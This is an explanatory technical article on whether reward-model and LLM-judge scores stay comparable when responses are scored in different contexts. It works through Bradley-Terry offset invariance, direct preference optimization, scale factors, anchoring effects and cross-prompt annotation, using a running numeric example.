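# Whether reward scores can be compared when each response is scored in a different context

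## How a response gets its score, and what can differ around it

Language model developers need to judge the quality of far more generated text than they could pay people to read, so they use other models for most of the scoring. A scoring model takes a request and the response to it, and returns a number. Developers use these numbers to pick the best of several drafts, choose training data, rank models and guide further training.

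A score depends on the context as well as the response. The same response can get a 4 under one set of instructions and a 3 under another, and two responses that each get a 4 may have answered different questions or faced different criteria. Researchers disagree about when such scores can be compared. Some hold that scores are meaningful only among responses scored in the same context. Others find that raw scores already carry useful information across questions, and still others hold that a shared scale is possible but has to be built.

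### Two kinds of scorer

A reward model is a language model trained to take a prompt (the user's question or request) and a response, and score the response's quality with a single number. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, write the standard version as *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the prompt and *y* is the response. The network processes both texts together, and a small final layer turns its internal representation of them into the score, which has no fixed range. The training data are usually pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the one people preferred labeled. Training usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Some reward models learn from ratings of single responses instead.

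An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare responses, with no special training needed. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the judge's evaluation as whatever the model generates from the material being judged combined with a context. The result may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. Under one typical prompt, the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. In pointwise scoring the judge scores each response on its own, while in pairwise judging it sees two responses together and picks the better one.

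Even with the request fixed, a judge's score depends on how the developer extracts it. Before the judge prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and the developer can take either the most likely score or the average weighted by probability. A judge that puts 60 percent on a 4 and 40 percent on a 2 yields 4 by the first method and 3.2 by the second. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods against human preferences. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases, partly because taking the most likely score often produced ties. On a nine-point scale, the most likely score was the same for both responses in 17 percent of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge, and in 35 percent with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

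The two kinds of scorer overlap. Some developers train a language model to write out which of two responses is better, and *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a generative reward model. Hong and colleagues give an ordinary reward model a set of example preferences to read, which changes its scores without retraining. With more examples, its accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 60.5 to 70.8 percent. Trained scorers can therefore depend on context much as prompted judges do.

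### What makes up the context

The context is everything the scorer reads besides the response. It always includes the prompt and, in a conversation, the earlier turns. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) removed the earlier turns and left only the last user message. The score of the final response changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations for all seventeen models they scored this way.

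A judge's context also includes its instructions, which set the scale. Gu and colleagues list 1 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 as common ranges, along with continuous scales from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Many developers add a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring the response. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge takes one criterion at a time and answers "yes", "part" or "no", and an overall score comes from a separate request. A trained scorer can also take criteria as input. In *RewardAnything* (2025), the score depends on a principle in plain language, the prompt and the response.

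A demonstration is a worked example with its score or verdict, placed in the judge's prompt. For each query, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) picks a random example from the same category, scores it once, and shows it to the judge alongside each of the four candidate responses. The judge prompt in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) includes other responses to the same prompt, with their human scores, when these are available.

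The context can also include other answers and earlier scores that nobody intended as a guide. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's average score on a creative-writing task fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The drop was almost the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The experimenters chose this task because the effect was strong there, so the result doesn't show how common such shifts are.

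Finally, the context can describe the user. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gives reward models a person's values and style preferences, and tests whether they rank pairs of responses as that person would. The best accuracy was 75 percent, on pairs chosen so that the right context always determines the correct ranking.

The effect of context on a comparison depends on whether the responses share it. A shared context is the same for all the responses being compared, while a per-response context differs between them. The random example in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* is shared among the four candidates for one query, so it does not distort the choice among them as long as it shifts their scores alike. It is no longer shared when someone compares candidates for different queries. Contexts can also differ between responses to the same prompt, for instance when software draws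 fresh examples for every call to the judge or a team revises its instructions halfway through a batch.

### Offsets, scale factors and reordering

Suppose a response would score *s* in one context and *a* × *s* + *b* in another, with *a* greater than zero. The offset *b* is the amount the new context adds to every score. More generous instructions might add a positive offset. The scale factor *a* stretches or compresses the gaps between scores. A judge that gives almost everything a 4 or a 5 has compressed them.

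A new context can also change which of two responses scores higher. An offset or scale factor common to all the responses cannot do this. The order changes when the context changes what counts as good, such as when one rubric rewards detail and another rewards brevity.

A developer who knows the offset and the scale factor can correct a score by subtracting the offset and dividing by the scale factor. Developers usually find these two values with anchors, which are responses whose proper scores are already known. Suppose two anchors should score 1.0 and 3.0 but score 4.0 and 5.0 in the new context. The scale factor is then 0.5 and the offset is 3.5, so a new response that scores 4.5 has a corrected score of 2.0. Real scores are noisy, so two anchors are far too few. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on a set of conversations that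 people have scored, then matching the mean and standard deviation of its scores to theirs. Selecting the anchors carefully helped most when the set was small and made little difference by the time it reached 128 anchors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted a separate offset and scale factor for each rubric and found the fits unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors.

No formula can separate two responses once a judge has given them the same score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per response from each of two commercial judges, and 27 percent of the pairs within a prompt still tied for one judge and 36 percent for the other. If the context changes which response scores higher, an adjustment that keeps higher scores above lower ones can't undo that change either. The only remedy is to score the responses again in a common context. Sometimes the developer wants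 the order to change, as when a description of the user is included for that purpose.

### A running example

Suppose the two responses to prompt A score 3.0 and 1.0, and the two responses to prompt B score 2.0 and 1.5. A developer who picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt gets the 3.0 and the 2.0. Pooling all four responses and keeping the top two gives the same pair.

Adding 2 to every score under B raises the scores to 4.0 and 3.5. The best response to each prompt stays the same, but the pooled filter now keeps both B responses and drops every A response. Multiplying the B scores by 3 instead would have the same result.

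The four numbers don't show whether the second selection is a mistake. The extra 2 points may come from a lenient context, or the responses to B may really be that much better, in which case the filter has improved. Subtracting each prompt's average would remove the 2 points in either case. Distinguishing between these explanations is only possible with an outside standard, such as human ratings that cover both prompts.

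A harder problem arises when responses to the same prompt are scored in different contexts. Suppose the judge scores the better response to prompt B after strict examples and gives it 2.0, then scores the weaker one after lenient examples, which raise its score from 1.5 to 2.5. Each context only adds an offset, but the order reverses because the offsets differ by more than the half point between the responses. The same offsets would not change the order under prompt A, where the gap is 2 points. Subtracting the prompt's average doesn't correct the order, since it changes both scores by the same amount.

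The examples in a judge's prompt can change how often it accepts the same answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested a small judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos, changing the four examples in its prompt while keeping the answers fixed. With three accepted examples and one rejected, the judge accepted 86 percent of the answers in one dataset and 83 percent in the other, compared with 56.5 and 63.5 percent for human annotators. With one accepted example and three rejected, it accepted 58 and 64 percent, close to the human rates.

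The exact size of the jump is somewhat uncertain because there was only one lenient set, and it also had a different mix of question types. Single examples shifted scores in the same direction, with accepted examples producing scores about 5 and 7 points higher than rejected ones. The effect was lopsided, so a developer cannot assume that strict examples lower scores by as much as lenient ones raise them, and would have to measure the shift for each set.

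### What each decision needs

The table shows how a difference between prompts affects five common uses of scores, assuming that all responses to one prompt share a context. If they do not, differences in context can affect all five uses.

| Decision | What has to be comparable | Offset that varies by prompt | Scale factor that varies by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | The order of responses to one prompt | No effect | No effect |
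| Keeping the top fraction of a dataset | The order of responses across the whole pool | Can change what stays | Can change what stays |
| Fixed acceptance threshold | Each score and a set level | Can change what passes | Can change what passes |
| Averaging over a benchmark, same prompts for every model | The differences between models on each prompt | Cancels | Gives some prompts more weight |
| Reinforcement learning on groups of responses to one prompt | The order and the gaps within each group | Cancels | Cancels if the method divides by the group's spread |

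In best-of-n selection, a model writes *n* responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so scores are compared only between responses to the same prompt.

When filtering a dataset, the developer can choose whether to compare scores across prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the top five responses overall drops the last prompt and adds a second response to the third prompt, which scored 0.7. This is an improvement only if a 0.7 on the third prompt really is better than a 0.6 on the last.

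A fixed threshold requires scores to stay on the same level from one pool to another, which a filter that keeps the top 30 percent of each pool does not. Adding 1 to every score in a pool leaves the top 30 percent unchanged but lets more responses over a fixed threshold. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a collection of responses with human ratings of helpfulness. For five of six reward models, the same threshold kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half, but 46 to 60 percent of the responses in a successor collection, HelpSteer2. The two collections differ in where their responses came from and who rated them, so some of the increase may reflect better responses.

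Offsets don't change how models' average scores compare on a benchmark as long as every model answers the same prompts in the same contexts, but scale factors can. If one model scores 3.0 on prompt A and 1.5 on prompt B, and its rival scores 1.0 and 2.0, the first model is 2 points ahead on A and half a point behind on B, so it wins on average. If the B scores are multiplied by 5, it falls 2.5 points behind on B and loses overall. When models answer different prompts, offsets matter too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five models different mixes of prompts in twenty ways, and the ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set in 0 to 12 of the twenty, depending on the reward model. Some of those rankings might have changed even with a perfect scorer, since a model can be better at one mix than at another.

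In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues say that scores should rank the responses to a prompt correctly, and that the gaps between scores should be proportional to the gaps in quality. Both properties concern a single prompt. A common method subtracts the average score for the group of responses from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any offset or scale factor that the whole group shares.

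The same holds when the score is the probability that a response beats a reference response to the same prompt, as Wang and colleagues describe for generative reward models. The reference is then part of the context. A strong reference lowers every score in the group, which does not harm comparisons within it. But if the examples in the judge's prompt differ between responses, the subtraction does not remove the effect of that difference, and training reinforces whichever response happened to be scored after lenient examples.

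## The view that scores mean something only within one context

Most reward models learn from annotators' choices between two responses to the same prompt. Such a choice doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both were poor, or how either would compare with a response to a different prompt. On this view, the scores can therefore only rank responses to the same prompt, and a 3.0 on one prompt can't be compared with a 2.0 on another.

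The case for this view rests on a short proof about how reward models learn.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952, and its classic use is to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. In reward modeling, the two responses are the competitors and the annotator's choice is the result. The probability that response *y*₁ beats response *y*₂ on prompt *x* is

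P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) gives a shorter form:

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a larger gap moves it towards 0 or 100. In the running example, the responses to prompt A score 3.0 and 1.0, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer the first one 88 percent of the time. The responses to prompt B score 2.0 and 1.5, so the predicted figure is 62 percent.

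Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If *y*₁ is the response the annotator chose, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

and the training loss is the average over all pairs. On prompt A, the loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose the response that scores 3.0, and 2.13 if the annotator chose the other one.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that this model assumes every response has a fixed true value, which each annotator perceives with a personal bias. It also assumes that the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, with the same spread for every prompt. The assumption of equal spread matters for the scale factor.

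### Why the offset drops out

Now add an offset *c*(*x*) to every score, where *c* can be any function of the prompt. The new score is *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*), and the probability that *y*₁ wins becomes

exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *c*(*x*)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *c*(*x*)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂) + *c*(*x*))]

= exp(*c*(*x*)) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) / {exp(*c*(*x*)) [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂))]}

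= exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂))]

This is the original probability. The loss doesn't change either, because it depends only on the gap:

[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *y*₂) + *c*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)

Every term in the average is the same as before, so the training loss is too, whatever the dataset. In the running example, raising the B scores to 4.0 and 3.5 leaves the predicted preference for the first response at 62 percent but changes which responses a pooled filter keeps. The training data fit both sets of scores equally well, and collecting more pairs of this kind doesn't change that. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

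The problem comes from which responses annotators compare, not from the Bradley-Terry model itself. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models, Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Each model has been compared with many others, so chains of comparisons link them all. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that when such chains link every competitor and a set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the results exactly, those scores are unique except for a constant that can be added to all of them without changing any comparison.

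In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, against another response to the same prompt. No chain of comparisons connects responses to different prompts, so a different constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing how its responses compare. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, accordingly describe a reward model as a separate Bradley-Terry model for every prompt, with one network representing all of them.

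In the proof, *x* can stand for the whole context that a reward model reads, including the prompt and any principle, set of examples or description of the user. If the two responses in every training pair shared a context, training does not determine the offset *c*(*x*) added to every score in that context. If a developer later scores two responses to the same prompt in different contexts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the gap between their scores includes the undetermined amount *c*(*x*₁) − *c*(*x*₂).

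### The same offset in direct preference optimization

Reward models are mainly used to train language models, and the undetermined offset does not change the best possible result of that training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. All reward functions in an equivalence class predict the same preferences, as shown above, and lead to the same optimal policy. A policy is the language model seen as the probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*) of each response *y* to prompt *x*.

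The second result applies to a common training goal. The developer wants high rewards but also wants the new policy *p* to stay close to a reference policy *p*₀, usually the model before this stage of training. For each prompt, the goal is to maximize the average, over responses drawn from *p*, of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)]

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The best policy turns out to be

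*p*\*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of *p*₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward, which gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[*p*\*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*). Substituting this into the goal turns it into

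β log *Z*(*x*) − β × (the average of log[*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*\*(*y* | *x*)])

The first term doesn't depend on *p*. The average in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *p* is from *p*\*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so *p*\* is the optimum.

Adding *c*(*x*) to the reward multiplies both the numerator of the formula for *p*\* and every term of *Z*(*x*) by exp(*c*(*x*)/β), so the factor cancels and the optimal policy stays the same. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference policy produces only the two responses to prompt B, each half the time. The optimal policy then produces the first response 73 percent of the time, whether the scores are 2.0 and 1.5 or 4.0 and 3.5.

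Direct preference optimization uses this cancellation to avoid training a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with β log[*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)] and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. The reward's other term, β log *Z*(*x*), depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within every pair.

The substitution also selects the member of each equivalence class for which *Z*(*x*) equals 1, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class has exactly one such member. Under this choice, a score of zero means that the trained policy is exactly as likely to write the response as the reference policy was. This meaning is definite, but it is relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy answers one prompt well and another badly, a response that scores zero on the first prompt may be much better than one that scores zero on the second.

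### Why the gaps may not be comparable either

So far, the gaps between scores have seemed safe. A gap of 2 on prompt A and a gap of 0.5 on prompt B would mean that the responses to A differ four times as much. This is where the assumption of equal spread comes in. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) drops it and gives each prompt its own noise level *q*(*x*). The probability that *y*₁ wins is then

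σ([*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)] / *q*(*x*))

Multiplying both the rewards and the noise on a prompt by the same positive number leaves this fraction unchanged. As *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* points out, the choices therefore determine only the reward gap divided by the noise. A standard reward model treats the noise as 1 everywhere, so differences in noise between prompts become differences in the scale of its rewards.

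*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the size of the effect in a simulation. When the noise doubles, the simulated annotator's accuracy on a pair it had labeled correctly 90 percent of the time falls to 75 percent. A reward model fitted to those labels would learn a gap of 2.2 between the two responses before the noise doubles and 1.1 after, a scale factor of 0.5, even though the responses are the same.

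Annotators may be less decisive on one prompt than on another because the responses are close in quality or because the difference between them is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent medical answer. Xing distinguishes these two cases. Both produce votes near 50–50, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both a small reward gap. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the product of the true gap and the annotator's attention. If attention is the same for every comparison and there is no default tendency, all the rewards share one scale factor, but if attention varies, comparisons alone cannot separate it from the size of the gap.

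Two pairs of responses can also get the same votes when their gaps in quality are very different. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry gaps would be the same, although the second improvement matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one vote on each pair, which shows the direction of the preference but not its strength. The size of the gap then has to come from whatever the network generalizes from other comparisons, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank*. They use annotators' response times as an extra clue to strength, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. But some annotators are faster than others, so they compare these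 times only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator.

Scale factors matter for training, as they do for benchmark averages. A model with limited capacity may not be able to give its best response to every prompt, so training has to trade some prompts off against others, and the scale factors determine how much a gain on one counts against a loss on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization and found that the loss on 27 percent of them was higher at the end than at the start, even though the overall loss fell.

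They also prove that no algorithm using only choices between responses to the same prompt can always find the most preferred model. In their example, one model removes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a second model makes improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. The second model ranks higher if only wins are counted, because it wins on two prompts and the first wins on one.

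Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar result by treating prompts as voters and the model's possible strategies as candidates. Each prompt ranks the strategies, but the rankings don't show how much better one strategy is than another. A strategy that is never the best on any prompt can still have the highest total value, and a method based on rankings can miss it. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the trained model can fall short of the best one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. Both proofs concern the worst case, so they show that training on choices can go wrong, but not how often it does.

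### Fixing the zero point during training

Several groups have changed the training loss so that it constrains the offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) needed to do this in *Helping or Herding?* because they were combining several reward models into an ensemble. If each model has its own offset on a prompt, the lowest or median score across models is meaningless. For example, a model with a very low offset would always supply the lowest score, and the others would have no influence. Averaging the models' scores is safer because it also averages their offsets, which leaves comparisons between responses to the same prompt intact.

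Their remedy is a small penalty on each training pair:

η × [*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *r*(*x*, *y*₂)]²

where η is a small positive number. The Bradley-Terry loss determines the gap, and the penalty is lowest when the two scores add up to zero. The responses to prompt A would move from 3.0 and 1.0 to 1.0 and −1.0, and those to prompt B from 2.0 and 1.5 to 0.25 and −0.25. Zero is now the midpoint of the pair.

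This solves the ensemble's problem because all the models train on the same pairs, so they are pushed towards the same zero on each prompt. But it doesn't put different prompts on a common scale, since the midpoint is zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. A filter that pools scores across prompts would now favor responses that clearly beat a weak rival. If the network had learned real differences in quality between prompts, the penalty would tend to remove them. The midpoints would mark the same level of quality only if the responses in the training pairs were equally good on average for every prompt.

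The penalty in Hong, Lee and colleagues is looser. It squares the average score of a whole training batch, which contains pairs from many prompts, so offsets that cancel within the batch are not penalised. In a batch with one pair from each prompt in the running example, scores of 3.0 and 1.0 for A and −1.75 and −2.25 for B average zero, as do scores of −1.0 and −3.0 for A and 2.25 and 1.75 for B. Both sets of scores keep the original gaps and incur no penalty, but they rank the two prompts in opposite orders. Shuffling the prompts into new batches makes exact cancellation rare, so the penalty still pulls each prompt's scores weakly towards zero, though the pull weakens as batches get larger.

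The penalty was meant to curb extreme scores, which the researchers link to reward models that overfit their training data and do badly on new text. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two responses, the strongest version of the penalty raised accuracy on the hardest pairs from 47.8 to 55.7 percent. Accuracy on the easiest pairs fell from 88.4 to 81.9 percent, and overall accuracy barely changed. These results don't show whether zero means the same thing on different prompts, because a prompt's offset doesn't affect which of its responses scores higher.

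Other methods set zero differently. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that shifted rewards to average zero on every prompt, and other work that used a human-written response as the baseline. The human baseline comes closest to giving zero a meaning outside the model, because a positive score then means the response is rated better than what a person wrote. But people write better answers to some prompts than to others. Each of these zeros is a convention, and it provides a common scale only if someone can show that the reference point is equally good for every prompt.

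### Where the argument stops

The proof applies to scores learned from pairs that share a context. If annotators compared a response to prompt A with a response to prompt B, the two prompts' offsets would no longer cancel, and the data would contain information about the difference between those offsets. Sun and colleagues note that their version of the model doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt.

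As Eisenstein and colleagues observe, the proof also doesn't apply to models fitted to absolute ratings, because adding an offset would move the predictions away from the ratings. It leaves open the case of an LLM judge that prints a score from 1 to 10, since a Bradley-Terry loss doesn't define that scale. Experiments are needed to determine whether the judge applies the same standard in every context.

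The claim that scores are reliable within one context also needs some qualification. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, varying only the random seeds. The models' accuracy on held-out pairs was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time. Some of those top responses may have been almost equal in quality, but a shared prompt doesn't guarantee that two models will rank responses in the same order.

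Xing shows that uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most votes in every pair favor the better response. Suppose responses 1, 2 and 3 have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators slightly prefer 1 to 2 and 1 to 3, but they prefer 2 to 3 five times as strongly in log-odds, because that difference is easier to see. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then put response 2 first. Votes from Chatbot Arena contain inconsistencies of this general kind, with cycles larger than chance would explain. However, those votes compare models across many prompts and don't show how common such reversals are within a single prompt.

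The proof's most important limit is that it treats *c*(*x*) as free to take any value on any prompt, while a real reward model uses the same network for all of them. If the network learns from thousands of pairs that factual errors lower a score, it may subtract a similar amount for an error on a new prompt. The loss neither requires nor prevents this. Accuracy on same-prompt pairs can't show whether a common scale has emerged, because two reward models with different offsets can have exactly the same accuracy. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) accept that the offset is arbitrary in theory, but they found that the average reward of a model's responses could be predicted from the prompt alone.

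## The view that raw scores already carry information across prompts

On this view, the offsets of a trained reward model carry information, even though the training loss does not constrain them. Responses to prompts that language models answer well tend to score higher than responses to prompts they answer badly, so raw scores help a developer choose among responses to different prompts.

To support this view, evidence has to show that the offsets follow a pattern and that the pattern tracks quality. A regular offset could still be misleading, for example if a reward model gave every coding answer 2 extra points.

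### Predicting scores from the prompt alone

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether the offsets follow a pattern. They took 4,000 prompts from a public collection, 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five language models from the Llama and Gemma families each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and a reward model scored the responses. The researchers then tried to predict each language model's average score on a prompt from the prompt's text alone. They used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers that a separate, off-the-shelf model uses to represent that text. They fitted one probe for each language model on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half.

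For the reward model OpenAssistant-RM, R² on the test prompts ranged from 0.46 to 0.59 across the five language models. R² is the fraction of the variation in the averages that the predictions account for, so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the overall average. Large random offsets would have made predictions this accurate impossible. R² was lower for two other reward models, at 0.29 to 0.45 for GRM-2B-RM and 0.22 to 0.44 for InternLM-RM. All three reward models were trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

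Some of this success comes from distinguishing the four kinds of prompt. Within mathematics, R² for OpenAssistant-RM fell to between 0.19 and 0.34. For GRM-2B-RM it ranged from −0.21 to 0.18, where a negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average for mathematics. Within coding, however, R² for GRM-2B-RM was 0.51 to 0.61.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference datasets usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a network may adopt a single scale because that helps it generalize across prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low rewards in training whatever the prompt, which would give prompts a common reference point.

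Scores can be predictable without being comparable across prompts. If a reward model added 2 points to every coding answer, the averages would be easier to predict, because the probe can detect coding prompts. The experiment included no human ratings that could be used to distinguish such a bonus from better answers.

The main use of these predictions doesn't resolve this. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used them for routing, which means choosing a language model to answer each prompt. Their router offered a better trade-off between reward and cost than sending every prompt to the same model. But a router compares the predicted scores of several models on one prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels. When cost matters, the router chooses a larger model only if the predicted gain exceeds a fixed price, so a one-point gap should mean roughly the same on every prompt, but the offset still has no effect.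 The experiment couldn't show whether equal gaps stood for equal improvements, because it used the reward model's own scores to measure the router's success.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a similar probe for six other reward models on HelpSteer2, and it accounted for 7 to 31 percent of the variation in the prompts' average scores. These averages covered only two responses per prompt, so they were much noisier than averages over 32 responses.

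### Asking annotators to compare across prompts

Offsets cancel in training only because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue for allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts, mainly because they expect the labels to be more accurate.

They assume that an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability σ(β × Δ), where Δ is the absolute difference in true value and β is the annotator's skill. Pairs that are further apart in value are easier to label correctly. In their main example, they also assume that the values of a model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Annotators then label 67.5 percent of random pairs correctly when β²*s*² is 1, 72.5 percent when it is 2, and 84.3 percent when it is 10. More skilled annotators and more varied responses improve the labels in the same way,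 because both increase β²*s*².

Pairing responses from different prompts adds variation when the average value differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose that average follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *t*. The difference in value between two responses then has variance 2*s*² if they answer the same prompt and 2*s*² + 2*t*² if they answer different prompts. If *t* equals *s*, the variance doubles and the average gap grows by 41 percent. An annotator who labeled 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly would then label 72.5 percent of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

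Sun and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions, the average gap across prompts is at least as large as the average gap within them. Their result on label accuracy covers any symmetric, single-peaked distribution, provided that all prompts share its basic shape and accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

The researchers had six language models write responses to prompts from two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They trained reward models on 40,000 labeled pairs of responses, either from the same prompt or from randomly matched prompts. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

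To find out why, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. In one, they paired the two middle-ranked responses, which were close in quality. Training on these same-prompt pairs often produced reward models of little use, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. In the other, they paired the best response with the worst, and the advantage of cross-prompt pairs shrank. The conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), adds that randomly chosen same-prompt pairs were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones. Ordinary preference data may therefore also have too little variation in quality within pairs.

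In these experiments, an existing reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels, with simulated errors, and graded the responses that the trained models picked. A reward model can compare any two responses because it gives each a number, but its own offsets then become part of the labels. A person may find it much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a correct proof. The theory ignores this difficulty by giving the annotator the same skill β for comparisons within a prompt and across prompts.

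The trained models were also tested only on choosing among responses to the same prompt. The test shows that cross-prompt labels can improve within-prompt ranking, but not that the resulting scores correctly rank responses to different prompts.

Wide gaps are also harder to estimate, because when one response nearly always wins, a small error in the estimated probability produces a large error in the gap. Estimating 99 percent instead of 99.5 percent lowers the Bradley-Terry gap from 5.3 to 4.6, while estimating 50 percent instead of 50.5 percent lowers it by only 0.02. Sun and colleagues accordingly note that the size of a gap is easiest to learn from responses of similar value, even though the labels for such pairs contain more errors.

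### Measuring what a filter keeps

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to check raw scores against an outside standard. It takes a pool of *N* responses to many prompts, keeps the *K* responses with the highest scores, and averages their human ratings:

*U* = (sum of the ratings of the kept responses) / *K*

The main pool came from HelpSteer and contained four responses to each of 378 prompts, or 1,512 in all. One annotator had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30 percent of the pool leaves 454 responses. A random 454 would have an average rating of 2.83, and the 454 with the highest ratings would average 3.73. Selecting by reward score gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33 across six reward models, which is 41 to 56 percent of the way from random selection to the maximum.

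A scorer could achieve some of this just by recognizing the best response to each prompt. To isolate the information that scores carry across prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centered the scores. They had two small language models each write six new responses to every prompt, then subtracted the average score of these twelve references from the score of each original response. This leaves the order within each prompt unchanged.

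In the running example, the responses to prompt A score 3.0 and 1.0, and those to prompt B score 2.0 and 1.5. If the references average 2.5 on A and 0.5 on B, the centered scores are 0.5 and −1.5 for A and 1.5 and 1.0 for B. A filter that keeps the two highest-scoring responses would keep one from each prompt if it used raw scores, but both responses to B if it used centered scores.

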